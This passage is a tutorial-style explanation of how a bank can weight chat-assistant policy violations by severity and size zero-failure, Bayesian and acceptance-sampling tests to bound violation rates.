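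Multiplying the levels also makes the ranking depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 only put the severity classes in order, and 1, 2 and 5 would do so equally well. With 1, 2 and 5, Clause C would score 5 and move from joint last place to first, even though the assistant had not changed.

The bank could choose levels that measure size, such as powers of ten, but it should then add them rather than multiply them. For Clause C at its limit, the frequency is 0.5 ≈ 10⁻⁰·³ and the cost is 20,000 ≈ 10⁴·³. The exponents add up to 4, which gives the correct $10,000. For Clause A, the exponents are 3.7 and 0. Adding them gives the correct $5,000, but multiplying them would give a score of zero.

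A matrix can still help the bank quickly decide which clauses to test first, before it has any test results. It works better if the levels have numerical boundaries, because someone can then check a rating against the data. Once the bank has violation rates and costs, though, sorting them into bands only loses information.

### A weighted score

A weighted score keeps the violation rates as numbers and multiplies each by a weight for severity:

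S = Σ wᵢ · pᵢ

With weights of 1, 3 and 10, the score at the limits is 1 × 5% + 3 × 1% + 10 × 0.1% = 9%. With a pass mark of 9%, the bank would accept an assistant that broke Clause A in 1% of relevant conversations, Clause B in 0.5% and Clause C in 0.6%, because its score would be 1% + 1.5% + 6% = 8.5%. This assistant would disclose customer data at six times the limit, and the expected loss would be $63,000 a month.

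The weights require much more than a ranking of the clauses by severity. A weight of 10 means that one percentage point on Clause C is as bad as ten on Clause A, whatever the current rates. The weight is also easy to misread, because a percentage point is 1,000 violations of Clause A but only five of Clause C. One disclosure therefore counts as much as 2,000 style breaches, a tenth of the number the costs imply.

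Weighting by cost alone would produce the opposite error. With weights of 1, 50 and 20,000, Clause C would account for 97% of the score at the limits, although it causes 53% of the expected loss. The correct weight is the cost multiplied by the number of relevant conversations, which gives a ratio of 1 : 4 : 100 for the three clauses.

Weights often start as verbal labels that someone turns into numbers. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026), a study of software that reads text from images, uses a language model to grade each reading error from 0 to 4. It then divides the grade by four, which treats the steps as equally spaced. An obvious error that a reader can repair from context counts as 0.25, and one that the reader can detect but not repair counts as 0.75. Three repairable errors therefore count as much as one that can't be repaired, which may be reasonable when the text is a novel but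 hardly when it is a prescription.

Yu and colleagues avoided equal steps in their own small benchmark, which tests how chatbots respond to US teenagers with mental health problems. With experts' help, they converted the four levels of a clinical assessment into 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the last step is six times as large as the first. The numbers are still a matter of judgement, but readers can see and dispute them.

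Weighting errors by severity sometimes changes the error rate very little. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, tested an assistant that answers questions about UK building regulations. Errors had a weight of 3 on life-safety questions, 2 on compliance questions and 1 on general questions. Across 97 test runs, the weighted error rate was on average 0.5 percentage points higher than the unweighted rate. For 87 of the 95 runs with raw records, the 95% interval for the difference included zero.

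These weights could not have changed the result much. The 150 questions had a total weight of 386, or 2.57 on average. Even if every error had been on a life-safety question, which had a weight of 3, the weighted rate would have been only 3 / 2.57 = 1.17 times the unweighted one. The weights were also unreliable, since a blind re-rating matched the original for only 91 of the 150 questions. Kappa was 0.226, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The thesis is therefore weak evidence that severity can be ignored elsewhere, especially at a bank where violations cost from $1 to $20,000 each.

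### Expected loss

Expected loss multiplies the number of relevant conversations Nᵢ, the violation rate pᵢ and the cost per violation cᵢ, and adds up the results:

E = Σ Nᵢ · pᵢ · cᵢ

The bank used the same quantities for its loss budget for Clause B. Applying the formula to all three clauses gives a total in dollars, which managers find easier to discuss than a score of 9%. The formula also helps to set priorities. If each clause's violation rate were at its limit, halving it would save $2,500 a month for Clause A, $2,000 for Clause B and $5,000 for Clause C.

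But the method makes the strongest assumption about severity. It measures all harms in a common unit and treats one disclosure as exactly as bad as 20,000 style breaches. A bank that took this literally should accept an extra disclosure every month in exchange for anything worth more than $20,000, which few banks would admit to the affected customer.

Expected loss is also an average that may not match any actual month's loss. At its limit, Clause C causes no disclosure in 61% of months, one in 30% and two or more in 9%. The expected monthly loss from this clause is $10,000, but the actual loss is zero, $20,000 or at least $40,000. A large bank can absorb this variation. A small firm that could be bankrupted by a rare loss should also consider the worst plausible month.

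The method can mislead when someone uses it to compare assistants, because the loss rises with the number of users. In their benchmark, Yu and colleagues estimated the potential harm from inadequate responses to teenagers in conversations about suicide attempts that caused injury. The estimate for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol was about 14 times that for Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5, although 12.5% of each model's responses fell below the benchmark's standard. The researchers assumed that OpenAI's platforms reach 59% of the relevant users and Anthropic's reach 3%. The estimated harm per conversation was about 0.34 for the OpenAI model and 0.52 for the Anthropic model, which reverses the order. The total helps show where improvements would protect the most people, but someone choosing between the models needs the figure per conversation.

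### When severity varies within a clause

So far, all violations of a clause have carried the same weight, but some can do much more harm than others. The assistant could violate Clause C by revealing that another customer has a savings account, or by giving a violent man his former partner's new address. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about errors in medical text. Its example is a patient who once received bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can leave the lungs permanently sensitive to high levels of oxygen. If a pre-operative assessment misses this, routine oxygen during the anaesthetic could be fatal. Omitting most other old prescriptions would probably do no harm, but a tester who only counted omissions would treat them all alike.

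Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright violations might cost a medium-sized chatbot platform in a year. They multiply 3.65 million queries by a 1% share of relevant queries, a 0.6% failure rate, a 0.2% chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit, and damages of $31,591. The product is about $14,000, which they report as on the order of $10,000. The estimate is only a rough illustration, partly because the 1% is a placeholder for an unknown figure.

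The damages come from 202 US court awards, most of which lie between about $345 and $2.9 million. The typical award of $31,591 is the midpoint of these awards on a logarithmic scale. An expected loss requires the arithmetic mean, which a few very large awards can pull far above the typical value. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, their mean is about $400,000, and the expected annual cost is closer to $180,000. The bank could similarly underestimate its expected loss for Clause C by using the cost of a typical disclosure.

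Two models with similar error rates can differ in how severe their errors are. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) compared open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, using a measure from earthquake research that describes how quickly events become rarer as they become more severe. Of 210 pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different severity distributions, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. The kind of error also varied with severity. Most mild errors (71%) were failures to retrieve a fact correctly, while 39% of severe errors were fabrications.

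This does not contradict the small effect in the building-regulations thesis, which weighted errors by the question asked, regardless of what the wrong answer said. Wang measured the severity of the errors themselves. The bank has reason to do the same, because two assistants may both break Clause B in 1% of refund conversations, but if one promises $30 on average and the other $300, the second will cost the bank much more.

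The violations then need grading for severity. A language model could do this cheaply, but its ratings may differ from those of the people affected. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compared how people and language models rated errors in picture descriptions. People rated colour errors and age errors 20 points apart. GPT-4o, now an old model, rated them only 2 points apart, a difference that could be due to chance. Clegg and colleagues suggest using several evaluators and calling in a person when they disagree about a critical case. If the bank's violation rate for Clause B were at the acceptable limit, 1,000 tests would produce about ten violations, few enough for a member of staff to grade them all.

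If the grades within a clause vary widely, the bank can split the clause. One clause could forbid revealing that someone is a customer, and a stricter one could forbid revealing addresses and transactions. Each would need its own limit and test cases, so the bank should split a clause only where the difference in harm justifies the extra testing.

### Large weights and unstable scores

A large severity weight magnifies chance variation in the test results as well as harm. Suppose the bank runs 1,000 test cases for each clause on an assistant whose true violation rates equal the limits. Each disclosure adds 1/1,000 × 500 × $20,000 = $10,000 to the estimated monthly loss. If Clauses A and B produce their expected numbers of violations, the estimate depends on how many disclosures happen to occur.

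| Disclosures in 1,000 tests | Probability | Estimated monthly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | $9,000 |
| 1 | 36.8% | $19,000 |
| 2 | 18.4% | $29,000 |
| 3 or more | 8.0% | $39,000 or more |

The same assistant could therefore appear to cost $9,000 or $29,000 a month. The standard error of the estimate, its typical distance from the true value, is

SE = √( Σ (Nᵢ · cᵢ)² · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / nᵢ )

where nᵢ is the number of test cases for clause i. The three clauses contribute $690, $1,260 and $10,000. Because the formula squares each contribution before adding, the total is about $10,100, and Clause C accounts for 98% of the variance. Testing Clauses A and B more thoroughly would hardly improve the estimate. To reduce the error from Clause C to the level of Clause B, the bank would need about 63,000 cases instead of 1,000.

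The bank would minimise the standard error by dividing the same 3,000 cases into about 2,510 for Clause C, 320 for Clause B and 170 for Clause A. The standard error would fall to about $6,900, which is still more than a third of the loss the bank is trying to measure. This division suits only the combined estimate, and 170 cases may be too few to check Clause A against its own limit.

Smaller weights produce a steadier score. With weights of 1, 3 and 10 and 1,000 cases per clause, the standard error is about 17% of the score (1.5 percentage points on a score of 9%), compared with 53% for expected loss. But the score is steadier mainly because it gives disclosures too little weight. Changing the weights can't make up for having too few observations of the most serious violations.

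### Why good results on minor clauses must not offset critical ones

When a method adds up results across clauses, a good result on one clause can offset a bad result on another. In the pooled unweighted rate, preventing five style breaches a month would offset a tenfold increase in disclosures. This is much harder with expected loss, but still possible. If the bank required only that the total stay below $19,000, an assistant that never broke Clauses A and B could cause 0.95 disclosures a month, or about 11 a year instead of the permitted six.

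A $20,000 saving elsewhere doesn't fully offset a disclosure priced at $20,000, because that figure leaves out the harm that nobody could price. If the price were complete, the bank and its customers together would be no worse off, but a customer whose transactions a stranger has read would still gain nothing from the assistant's polite greetings to other people.

Letting a drop in minor breaches offset serious ones also affects what a team works on. Better instructions might halve style breaches in an afternoon, whereas preventing disclosures may mean rebuilding how the assistant retrieves customer records. A team that has to meet a single combined target will understandably start with the style breaches.

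Some researchers avoid combined scores. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how dangerous language models could be if someone tried to misuse them. It reports a pair of results: how often a model complies with harmful requests, and how severe its output is when it does. It also measures hazardous knowledge and resistance to pressure. It does not add the results together because the units differ and the sum would be meaningless.

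The bank does not have to go that far, because it has a common unit for part of the harm. It can require the assistant to pass the hard gate for Clause C and stay within every clause's limit. It can also cap total expected loss, so that permitted harm cannot accumulate as the policy grows. Expected loss can then help the bank choose between versions that meet all these conditions.

Even that choice needs some judgement. Suppose two versions do equally well on Clause C. Version X breaks Clause A in 3% of conversations and Clause B in 0.8%, while version Y breaks them in 1% and 0.9%. For these two clauses, the expected loss is $6,200 a month with X and $4,600 with Y. Y saves $1,600 because its style is better, but it misleads eight more customers a month about refunds, so the bank could reasonably choose X.

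## How many clean tests bound a violation rate

The bank must decide how many test cases to run for each clause before it can check any of its limits. For Clause B, 100 refund cases without a violation were too few, because the upper bound on the violation rate was still 2.95%, above the 1% limit. The smallest test that can show a limit is met is a zero-failure test, which the assistant passes only if it commits no violations.

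### The zero-failure formula

If the true violation rate is p, the assistant gets through n independent cases without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A false pass occurs when an assistant whose rate is above the limit L gets through all n cases by luck. That is most likely when its rate is only just above the limit, so it is enough to do the calculation for p = L. At 95% confidence, the bank wants the probability of a false pass to be at most α = 5%, where α is one minus the confidence level:

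(1 − L)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − L) ≤ ln α. Since ln(1 − L) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − L)

For Clause B, this is ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = −2.9957 / −0.01005 = 298.07, which the bank rounds up to 299. An assistant exactly at the limit would have a 5.004% chance of passing all 298 cases and a 4.95% chance of passing all 299.

| Limit | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
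|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (Clause A) | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% (Clause B) | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% (Clause C) | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At 95% confidence, the three clauses need 59, 299 and 2,995 clean cases. Clause C accounts for 89% of the total. The assistant takes six months to have that many conversations relevant to Clause C, so the bank will have to write most of these cases itself.

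The formula is much older than language models. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which inspects meat, poultry and egg products, uses it to plan sampling. FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* gives the number of samples an inspector needs for a good chance of finding at least one violation. That chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the sample sizes are the same as those needed to bound a violation rate with clean tests. Where the FSIS table overlaps with the one above, the only difference is that FSIS gives 300 instead of 299 for a 1% rate at 95%.

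FSIS also shows what violation rates a fixed number of samples can detect. With about 800 samples, an inspector has a 95% chance of finding a violation that affects 0.37% of the population, and a 90% chance if it affects 0.29%. The bank can do the same calculation when its test set already exists. If all n cases are clean, the upper bound on the violation rate is 1 − α^(1/n) at confidence level 1 − α.

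*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) does this for eight public sets of test questions for language models. Seven have at least the 299 cases needed for a 1% limit, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A clean result on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench gives an upper bound of 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would have a 59.4% chance of a clean result on a set of that size. A bank that bought a ready-made set of a similar size could therefore check a limit like Clause B's, but not one like Clause C's.

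All these numbers assume independent cases, so 299 rewordings of ten refund requests would not be enough. They also assume that the judge notices every violation. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that reviewers who miss half of the violations need more than 119 clean transcripts to bound a 5% rate, instead of the usual 59.

### The rule of three

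A shortcut makes the calculation easy to do without a calculator. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small rates ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The formula then reduces to

upper bound ≈ 3/n, or n ≈ 3/L

Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 50 such operations can rule out a complication rate above about 6%, but cannot rule out a rate of 3%.

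For the bank's three clauses, the rule gives 60, 300 and 3,000 cases, slightly more than the exact numbers. Both approximations raise the number of cases, so the rule never gives too few. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, consider it accurate above 30 cases, where it overstates the bound by less than half a percentage point. The error grows quickly in smaller tests. With 10 clean cases, the rule gives a bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 25.9%.

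*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a study of how to test AI evaluation methods, had only 20 cases for one of its checks. None produced a false signal, so the upper bound on the false-signal rate was 13.9%, which the rule of three approximates as 15%. The check passed because this bound was below the study's preset tolerance of 20%. With a tolerance of 10%, it would have needed at least 29 cases, all without a false signal, to pass.

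A clean test gives 95% confidence if it is large enough that an assistant at the limit would produce about 3 violations on average. Seeing none is then surprising enough to be evidence that the true rate is below the limit. The average needed is 2.3 violations for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%.

### The price of a tighter limit and of more confidence

If the bank tightened the limit for Clause C from 0.1% to 0.01%, it would need 29,956 clean cases instead of 2,995. Violations at the new limit would be ten times rarer, so the test would need about ten times as many cases before three violations were likely to turn up. Limits so low that the number of cases becomes impractical need methods other than ordinary testing.

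Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra cases. At Clause C's limit, each clean case multiplies the probability of a false pass by 0.999, so 693 clean cases halve it. Going from 95% to 99% confidence cuts that probability from 5% to 1% and takes 1,608 more cases, about half as many again. Reaching 99.9% would take another 2,302.

Suppose the bank has a budget of 5,000 test cases. Testing all three clauses takes 3,353 cases at 95% confidence and 5,152 at 99%. Raising only Clause C to 99% brings the total to 4,961, which is a sensible use of the budget because a false pass on Clause C does the most harm.

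The 1,608 extra cases needed to raise confidence from 95% to 99% add less protection than that increase suggests, though. An assistant that discloses customer data at twice the limit already has only a 0.25% chance of passing the first 2,995 cases. The extra cases mainly guard against an assistant slightly above the limit, which might cause seven disclosures a year instead of six. If good test cases are expensive to write, the bank may do better to spend the money on making the first 2,995 more realistic.

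A clean result on 4,603 cases lets the bank report with 99% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%, and with 95% confidence that it is below 0.065%, or about four disclosures a year. The bank does not have to choose between the lower bound and the higher confidence level, because the same evidence supports both statements.

### Why a cleverer calculation does not help

A better statistical method can't reduce the 2,995 cases needed if the cases are independent random draws and the bank assumes nothing about the violation rate beforehand. Suppose the bank requires that an assistant that never discloses data always passes. Its tests are always clean, so every clean test must count as a pass. An assistant at the 0.1% limit then has a probability of at least 0.999ⁿ of passing a test of n cases, and this stays above 5% until n reaches 2,995.

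Birbil and Chi (2026), in *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, prove a more general version. They compare a system that never violates a rule with one that does so at rate p. The second produces n clean cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which for rates up to one half is at least e^(−2np). When that happens, the results of the two systems are identical, and no calculation can tell them apart. For any method to distinguish them with an error probability of at most δ, the number of cases must be at least

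n ≥ ln(1 / 2δ) / 2p

With δ = 5% and p = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 1,151 cases. It is below 2,995 because the proof uses loose inequalities, but it grows in the same way, so halving the rate doubles the minimum number of cases for any method.

Birbil and Chi avoid the problem by calculating the violation rate instead of sampling. They study systems that forecast something, such as electricity demand, and feed the forecast into a linear optimisation program, whose equations give the violation rate around a given input. Nobody has such equations for a bank's chat assistant, so the bank can't use this method. It can test cases where violations are likely instead of drawing cases at random, but the share of violations among those cases doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use.

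### The upper bound when violations occur

Suppose the bank runs 300 refund cases and finds one forbidden promise. The assistant has failed the zero-failure test, but the bank still wants to know how high the true rate could be. The Clopper-Pearson bound extends the earlier reasoning to this case. For k violations in n cases, it is the rate p at which a result this good or better would have probability α:

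Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summed from i = 0 to k

With k = 0, only the term (1 − p)ⁿ remains, so the equation gives the zero-failure bound. With k = 1 and n = 300, the equation is (1 − p)³⁰⁰ + 300p(1 − p)²⁹⁹ = 0.05, and its solution is p = 1.57%. The spreadsheet formula for the bound is BETA.INV(0.95, k + 1, n − k), which here is BETA.INV(0.95, 2, 299).

The usual plus-or-minus formula, which adds 1.96 standard errors to the observed rate, gives lower figures for the same results.

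| Violations in 300 cases | Observed rate | Upper end, plus-or-minus formula | Exact upper bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.99% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 0.99% | 1.57% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 1.59% | 2.08% |
| 3 | 1.00% | 2.13% | 2.56% |

With one violation, whether the assistant meets the 1% limit depends on the formula. The plus-or-minus formula puts it just under the limit, but under the exact bound a rate of 1.5% is still compatible with the result.

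The shortcut fails near zero because it estimates the uncertainty from the observed rate. When a test happens to find too few violations, the interval narrows around an estimate that is too low, and can miss the true rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that adding cases does not reliably fix this. At a true rate of 0.5%, a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate in 94.5% of tests with 591 cases, but in only 79.2% of tests with 592.

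The drop is sudden because about 15% of tests produce exactly one violation, and their intervals all start to miss the true rate at the same sample size. After one violation in 591 cases, the interval's upper end is 0.5006%, just high enough to include the true rate. After one in 592, it is 0.4997%, which is too low. Nearly all the misses are on the dangerous side, with the whole interval below the true rate.

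Brown and colleagues also criticise the Clopper-Pearson interval as "wastefully conservative" because it often covers the true rate more than 95% of the time. They prefer alternatives such as the Wilson interval, as does *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. That advice is reasonable for estimating how good a model is, but the alternatives give up some protection when used to set a pass mark. A one-sided Wilson bound would let the bank stop after 268 clean cases for Clause B, but an assistant whose true violation rate is exactly at the limit would then pass 6.8% of the time instead of 5%. Brown and colleagues allow an exception for anyone who needs the stated confidence level to hold strictly, which includes a bank that has promised its managers 95%.

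Software can also mislead in the other direction. Many programs report a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, a help page for a statistics program, points out that with zero events the "95%" interval gives 97.5% confidence. After 299 clean cases, the upper end of that interval is 1.23%, and a tester who didn't notice the difference would report that Clause B had failed. The bank needs a one-sided 95% bound, which equals the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval.

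The zero-failure test can also fail assistants that meet the limit. An assistant that breaks Clause B in 0.3% of refund conversations, well below the limit, has a 59% chance of at least one violation in 299 cases. Plans that allow a few failures reduce this risk but require more cases.

### Starting from a prior

To state the probability that its assistant meets the limit, the bank needs a prior distribution for the violation rate. This is usually a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), because it is easy to update. After *k* violations in *n* cases, it becomes Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*). *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) interprets the prior as equivalent to having already seen *a* violations in *a* + *b* cases.

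When a = 1 and the test is clean, the probability that the true rate is above the limit is (1 − L)ⁿ⁺ᵇ. This is the zero-failure formula with b extra cases, so the prior saves the bank b test cases:

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − L) − b

For other values of *a*, the calculation needs a computer. The last column of the table shows how many clean cases the bank would need for Clause B before it could say there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 1%.

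| Prior | Average rate before the test | Chance before the test that the rate is below 1% | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), every rate equally likely | 50% | 1% | 298 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), the "Jeffreys" prior | 50% | 6% | 191 |
| Beta(1, 99), optimistic | 1% | 63% | 200 |
| Beta(2, 98), more sceptical | 2% | 26% | 374 |

Statisticians use either of the first two priors to assume as little as possible, yet one requires 107 more cases than the other. Winkler and colleagues conclude that such priors aren't neutral when no events have occurred.

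Winkler and colleagues prefer to include existing knowledge in the estimate. They take an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in which 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent. Winkler and colleagues instead choose a prior with an average of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.75%, which gives an upper bound of 0.11% after the same 167 patients.

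The absence of reactions in 167 patients is weak evidence that the new agent is safer, because an agent as risky as the old one would produce the same result 78% of the time. Yet the estimated average risk falls from 0.15% to 0.022%, because the chosen prior, Beta(0.042, 27.96), already puts most of its probability on rates very close to zero. A bank could also choose too favourable a prior without meaning to. If it treated 299 clean cases from the previous version as evidence about the new one, the prior alone would meet the standard for Clause B and the new version would need no tests.

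The bank should therefore use 299 cases and no prior for the formal pass mark, because the people who want the release would otherwise have a say in how optimistic the prior is. If the bank reports a Bayesian probability in addition, it should also show the result under a sceptical prior.

Priors are more useful for deciding how much confidence the bank needs, which the 95% convention doesn't settle. Kaur considers two possible violation rates, one twice the other, and asks how far a clean test shifts the odds between them. Suppose the bank initially thinks 1% and 0.5% are equally likely. An assistant with a 1% violation rate would complete 299 cases without a violation 5.0% of the time, and one with a 0.5% rate would do so 22.3% of the time. After a clean test, the probability of the lower rate is 22.3 / (22.3 + 5.0) = 82%, less than the 95% a manager might expect.

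Kaur then derives the required shift in the odds from how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay unnecessarily. If release is 100 times as bad, and the two rates were equally likely at first, the odds have to move by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean cases to separate 1% from 0.5%, and 9,204 to separate 0.1% from 0.05%. The second figure is about three times what the bank planned for Clause C. The standard is demanding partly because an assistant at 0.05% already meets the limit, and the bank may not care much whether the true rate is just above or just below 0.1%. Still, to do the calculation, the bank has to state how much worse a false pass is than a delay.

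### An upper bound is not a best estimate

Using an upper bound as the violation rate in other calculations can mislead the bank. Winkler and colleagues give the example of a newborn daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. By the rule of three, the test's false-positive rate was at most 3 in 13,000. Using this seemingly cautious bound as the actual rate made the disorder seem less likely, giving a probability of 1.8% instead of the 5.3% obtained with the average false-positive rate from a prior based on expert advice.

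For the bank, the error would usually go the other way. After 2,995 clean cases for Clause C, using the upper bound of 0.1% as the violation rate gives an expected loss of $10,000 a month. If every rate was equally likely before the test, the average rate afterwards is 1 / 2,997 = 0.033%, and the expected loss is about $3,300. With the Jeffreys prior, the expected loss is about half that.

Adding up the upper bounds for several clauses exaggerates the total risk further. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three figures gives a more pessimistic result than the 5% level suggests, because the rates are unlikely to all be at their upper bounds at once. The bank should compare each clause's upper bound with its limit, and use average rates to calculate the total expected loss.

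## Pass rules that allow some failures

A zero-failure test also rejects many good assistants. Suppose the bank's assistant breaks Clause B in 0.1% of refund conversations, a tenth of the limit. The probability that it completes 299 cases without a violation is 0.999²⁹⁹ = 74.1%, so it fails the test 26% of the time. If the bank tests a new version of this quality every month, the Clause B test alone will block about three releases a year.

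These are false fails. Each involves a real forbidden promise that someone should read, but the assistant's true rate is still far below the limit. A false fail delays improvements and sends staff looking for a problem that the bank had already decided to tolerate. Frequent false fails also undermine the test, because a team that has seen three in a year will argue for an exception at the next failure, when the version may really be bad. The bank can avoid most false fails by running more cases and letting the assistant pass with a few violations.

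### Acceptance numbers

The acceptance number c is the largest number of violations with which the assistant still passes. To keep the protection of the zero-failure test, an assistant exactly at the limit L must have a probability of at most α of producing c or fewer violations in n cases:

Σ C(n, i) · Lⁱ · (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ α, summed from i = 0 to c

The sum is the same as in the Clopper-Pearson bound, except that the rate is fixed at the limit and n is the unknown. In a spreadsheet, the sum is BINOM.DIST(c, n, L, TRUE), and the bank increases n until the result is 5% or less. With one violation allowed and a limit of 1%, the bank needs 473 cases. An assistant with a true violation rate of 1% has a 0.86% chance of no violations in 473 cases and a 4.12% chance of exactly one, for a total of 4.98%.

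| Violations allowed | Cases needed | Highest observed rate that passes | False fails at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% | 25.9% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 773 | 0.39% | 0.8% |

All four plans pass an assistant whose violation rate is at the limit no more than 5% of the time, so the extra cases only reduce false fails. Whether they are worth running depends on how much the needless delay from a false fail costs the bank. For an assistant with a 0.1% violation rate, allowing one violation instead of zero takes 174 more cases per release and prevents a false fail in 17.6% of releases, which is about 990 extra cases per false fail prevented. Going from one to two takes about 2,800 extra cases per false fail prevented, and going from two to three takes about 8,100. If a needless delay costs as much as running 2,000 cases, the bank should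 allow one violation.

The answer changes for an assistant that is good but closer to the limit. At a true rate of 0.3%, the same three steps take about 980, 1,300 and 1,700 extra cases per false fail prevented, so the bank should allow all three violations. The bank therefore needs a rough estimate of its assistants' usual violation rate before it chooses a plan, and it can get this from old test results.

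Clause C has a hard gate, so its acceptance number is zero. An assistant with a true violation rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the clause's limit, will fail the 2,995-case test 26% of the time. The bank accepts these false fails for this clause because every disclosure deserves an investigation anyway.

### The operating characteristic curve

A pass rule is easiest to judge from the probability that it passes assistants of different quality.

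| True violation rate | 299 cases, 0 allowed | 473 cases, 1 allowed | 628 cases, 2 allowed | 773 cases, 3 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74.1% | 91.8% | 97.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.3% | 40.7% | 58.5% | 70.8% | 79.6% |
| 0.5% | 22.3% | 31.5% | 39.2% | 46.0% |
| 1% (the limit) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 0.24% | 0.08% | 0.03% | 0.01% |

Each column, plotted as a graph, is an operating characteristic curve. A perfect test would pass every assistant with a violation rate below 1% and none above it, so its curve would drop straight down at that limit. Larger tests come closer to this shape, but even with 773 cases, an assistant with a violation rate of 0.5% fails more often than it passes.

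The curve comes from acceptance sampling, in which an inspector accepts or rejects a whole batch of goods, called a lot, based on a random sample. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, Dodge and Romig popularised the method, and the US military originally applied it to bullets in the Second World War. The military had to test some bullets to reduce the risk of disaster in battle, but testing all of them would have left none to ship. NIST stresses that the main purpose is to decide whether a lot is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality. The bank's test has the same purpose. A result of three violations in 773 cases is a pass, but the true violation rate could easily be twice the observed 0.39%.

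Inspectors describe a plan by two points on its curve. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* calls one the acceptable quality level (AQL), a defect rate at which the producer wants the plan to accept lots with high probability. The producer's risk is the chance that the plan rejects a lot at that level. The other point is the lot tolerance percent defective, a defect rate high enough that the consumer would find it unacceptable, and the consumer's risk is the chance that the plan accepts such a lot. For the bank, the producer is the team that builds the assistant and the consumers are the customers who use it. The producer's risk is the probability of a false fail, and the consumer's risk is the probability of a false pass.

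The bank's 1% limit corresponds to the lot tolerance percent defective, but many industrial tables of sampling plans use the AQL. A plan with an AQL of 1% is designed to accept lots with 1% defects nearly every time, whereas the bank wants a 95% chance of rejecting an assistant with a 1% violation rate.

Statistical labels such as "Type I error" can cause a similar mix-up. NIST uses that term for the producer's risk, while *Plans for Acceptance Sampling by Attributes When Observations Are Destructive* (Bernburg and Klauenberg, 2025) uses it for the consumer's risk. Both uses are correct, because the label depends on which hypothesis the tester sets out to disprove. The terms "false pass" and "false fail" avoid the confusion.

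### Setting both risks in advance

The plans so far fix the false-pass risk, and the number of violations allowed then determines the false-fail risk. An organisation can also fix both risks. *Optimum Multiple Sampling Plan Based on the Process Capability Index* (2026) describes this as a widely used way to design a plan. The designer chooses an acceptable rate and an unacceptable one, with a risk for each, and looks for a plan whose curve passes through both points.

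Suppose the bank wants an assistant with a 0.3% violation rate to pass at least 95% of the time, and one with a 1% rate to pass at most 5% of the time. The smallest single test that does both has 1,312 cases and allows seven violations. An assistant with a 0.3% rate fails it 4.7% of the time. The test needs more than four times as many cases as the zero-failure test because the two rates are close together, and it would need even more if they were closer.

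By the same calculation, to have a 95% chance of passing a zero-failure test of 299 cases, the assistant needs a true violation rate of about 0.017%, nearly 60 times lower than the 1% limit. With 773 cases and three violations allowed, a rate of 0.18% is enough. A manager who approves a 1% limit and a zero-failure test may not realise that the team then has to get the violation rate far below 1% to pass reliably.

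The two risks do not have to be equal. Bernburg and Klauenberg report that ISO 2859-2, the international standard for isolated lots, limits the consumer's risk to approximately 10% and the producer's risk to 5%. With those risks and the same two violation rates, the bank would need about 1,050 cases and could allow six violations. The standard therefore allows a higher risk of accepting a bad lot than the bank allows of accepting a bad assistant. A bank that wanted to protect customers more than its release schedule would set the consumer's risk below the producer's risk.

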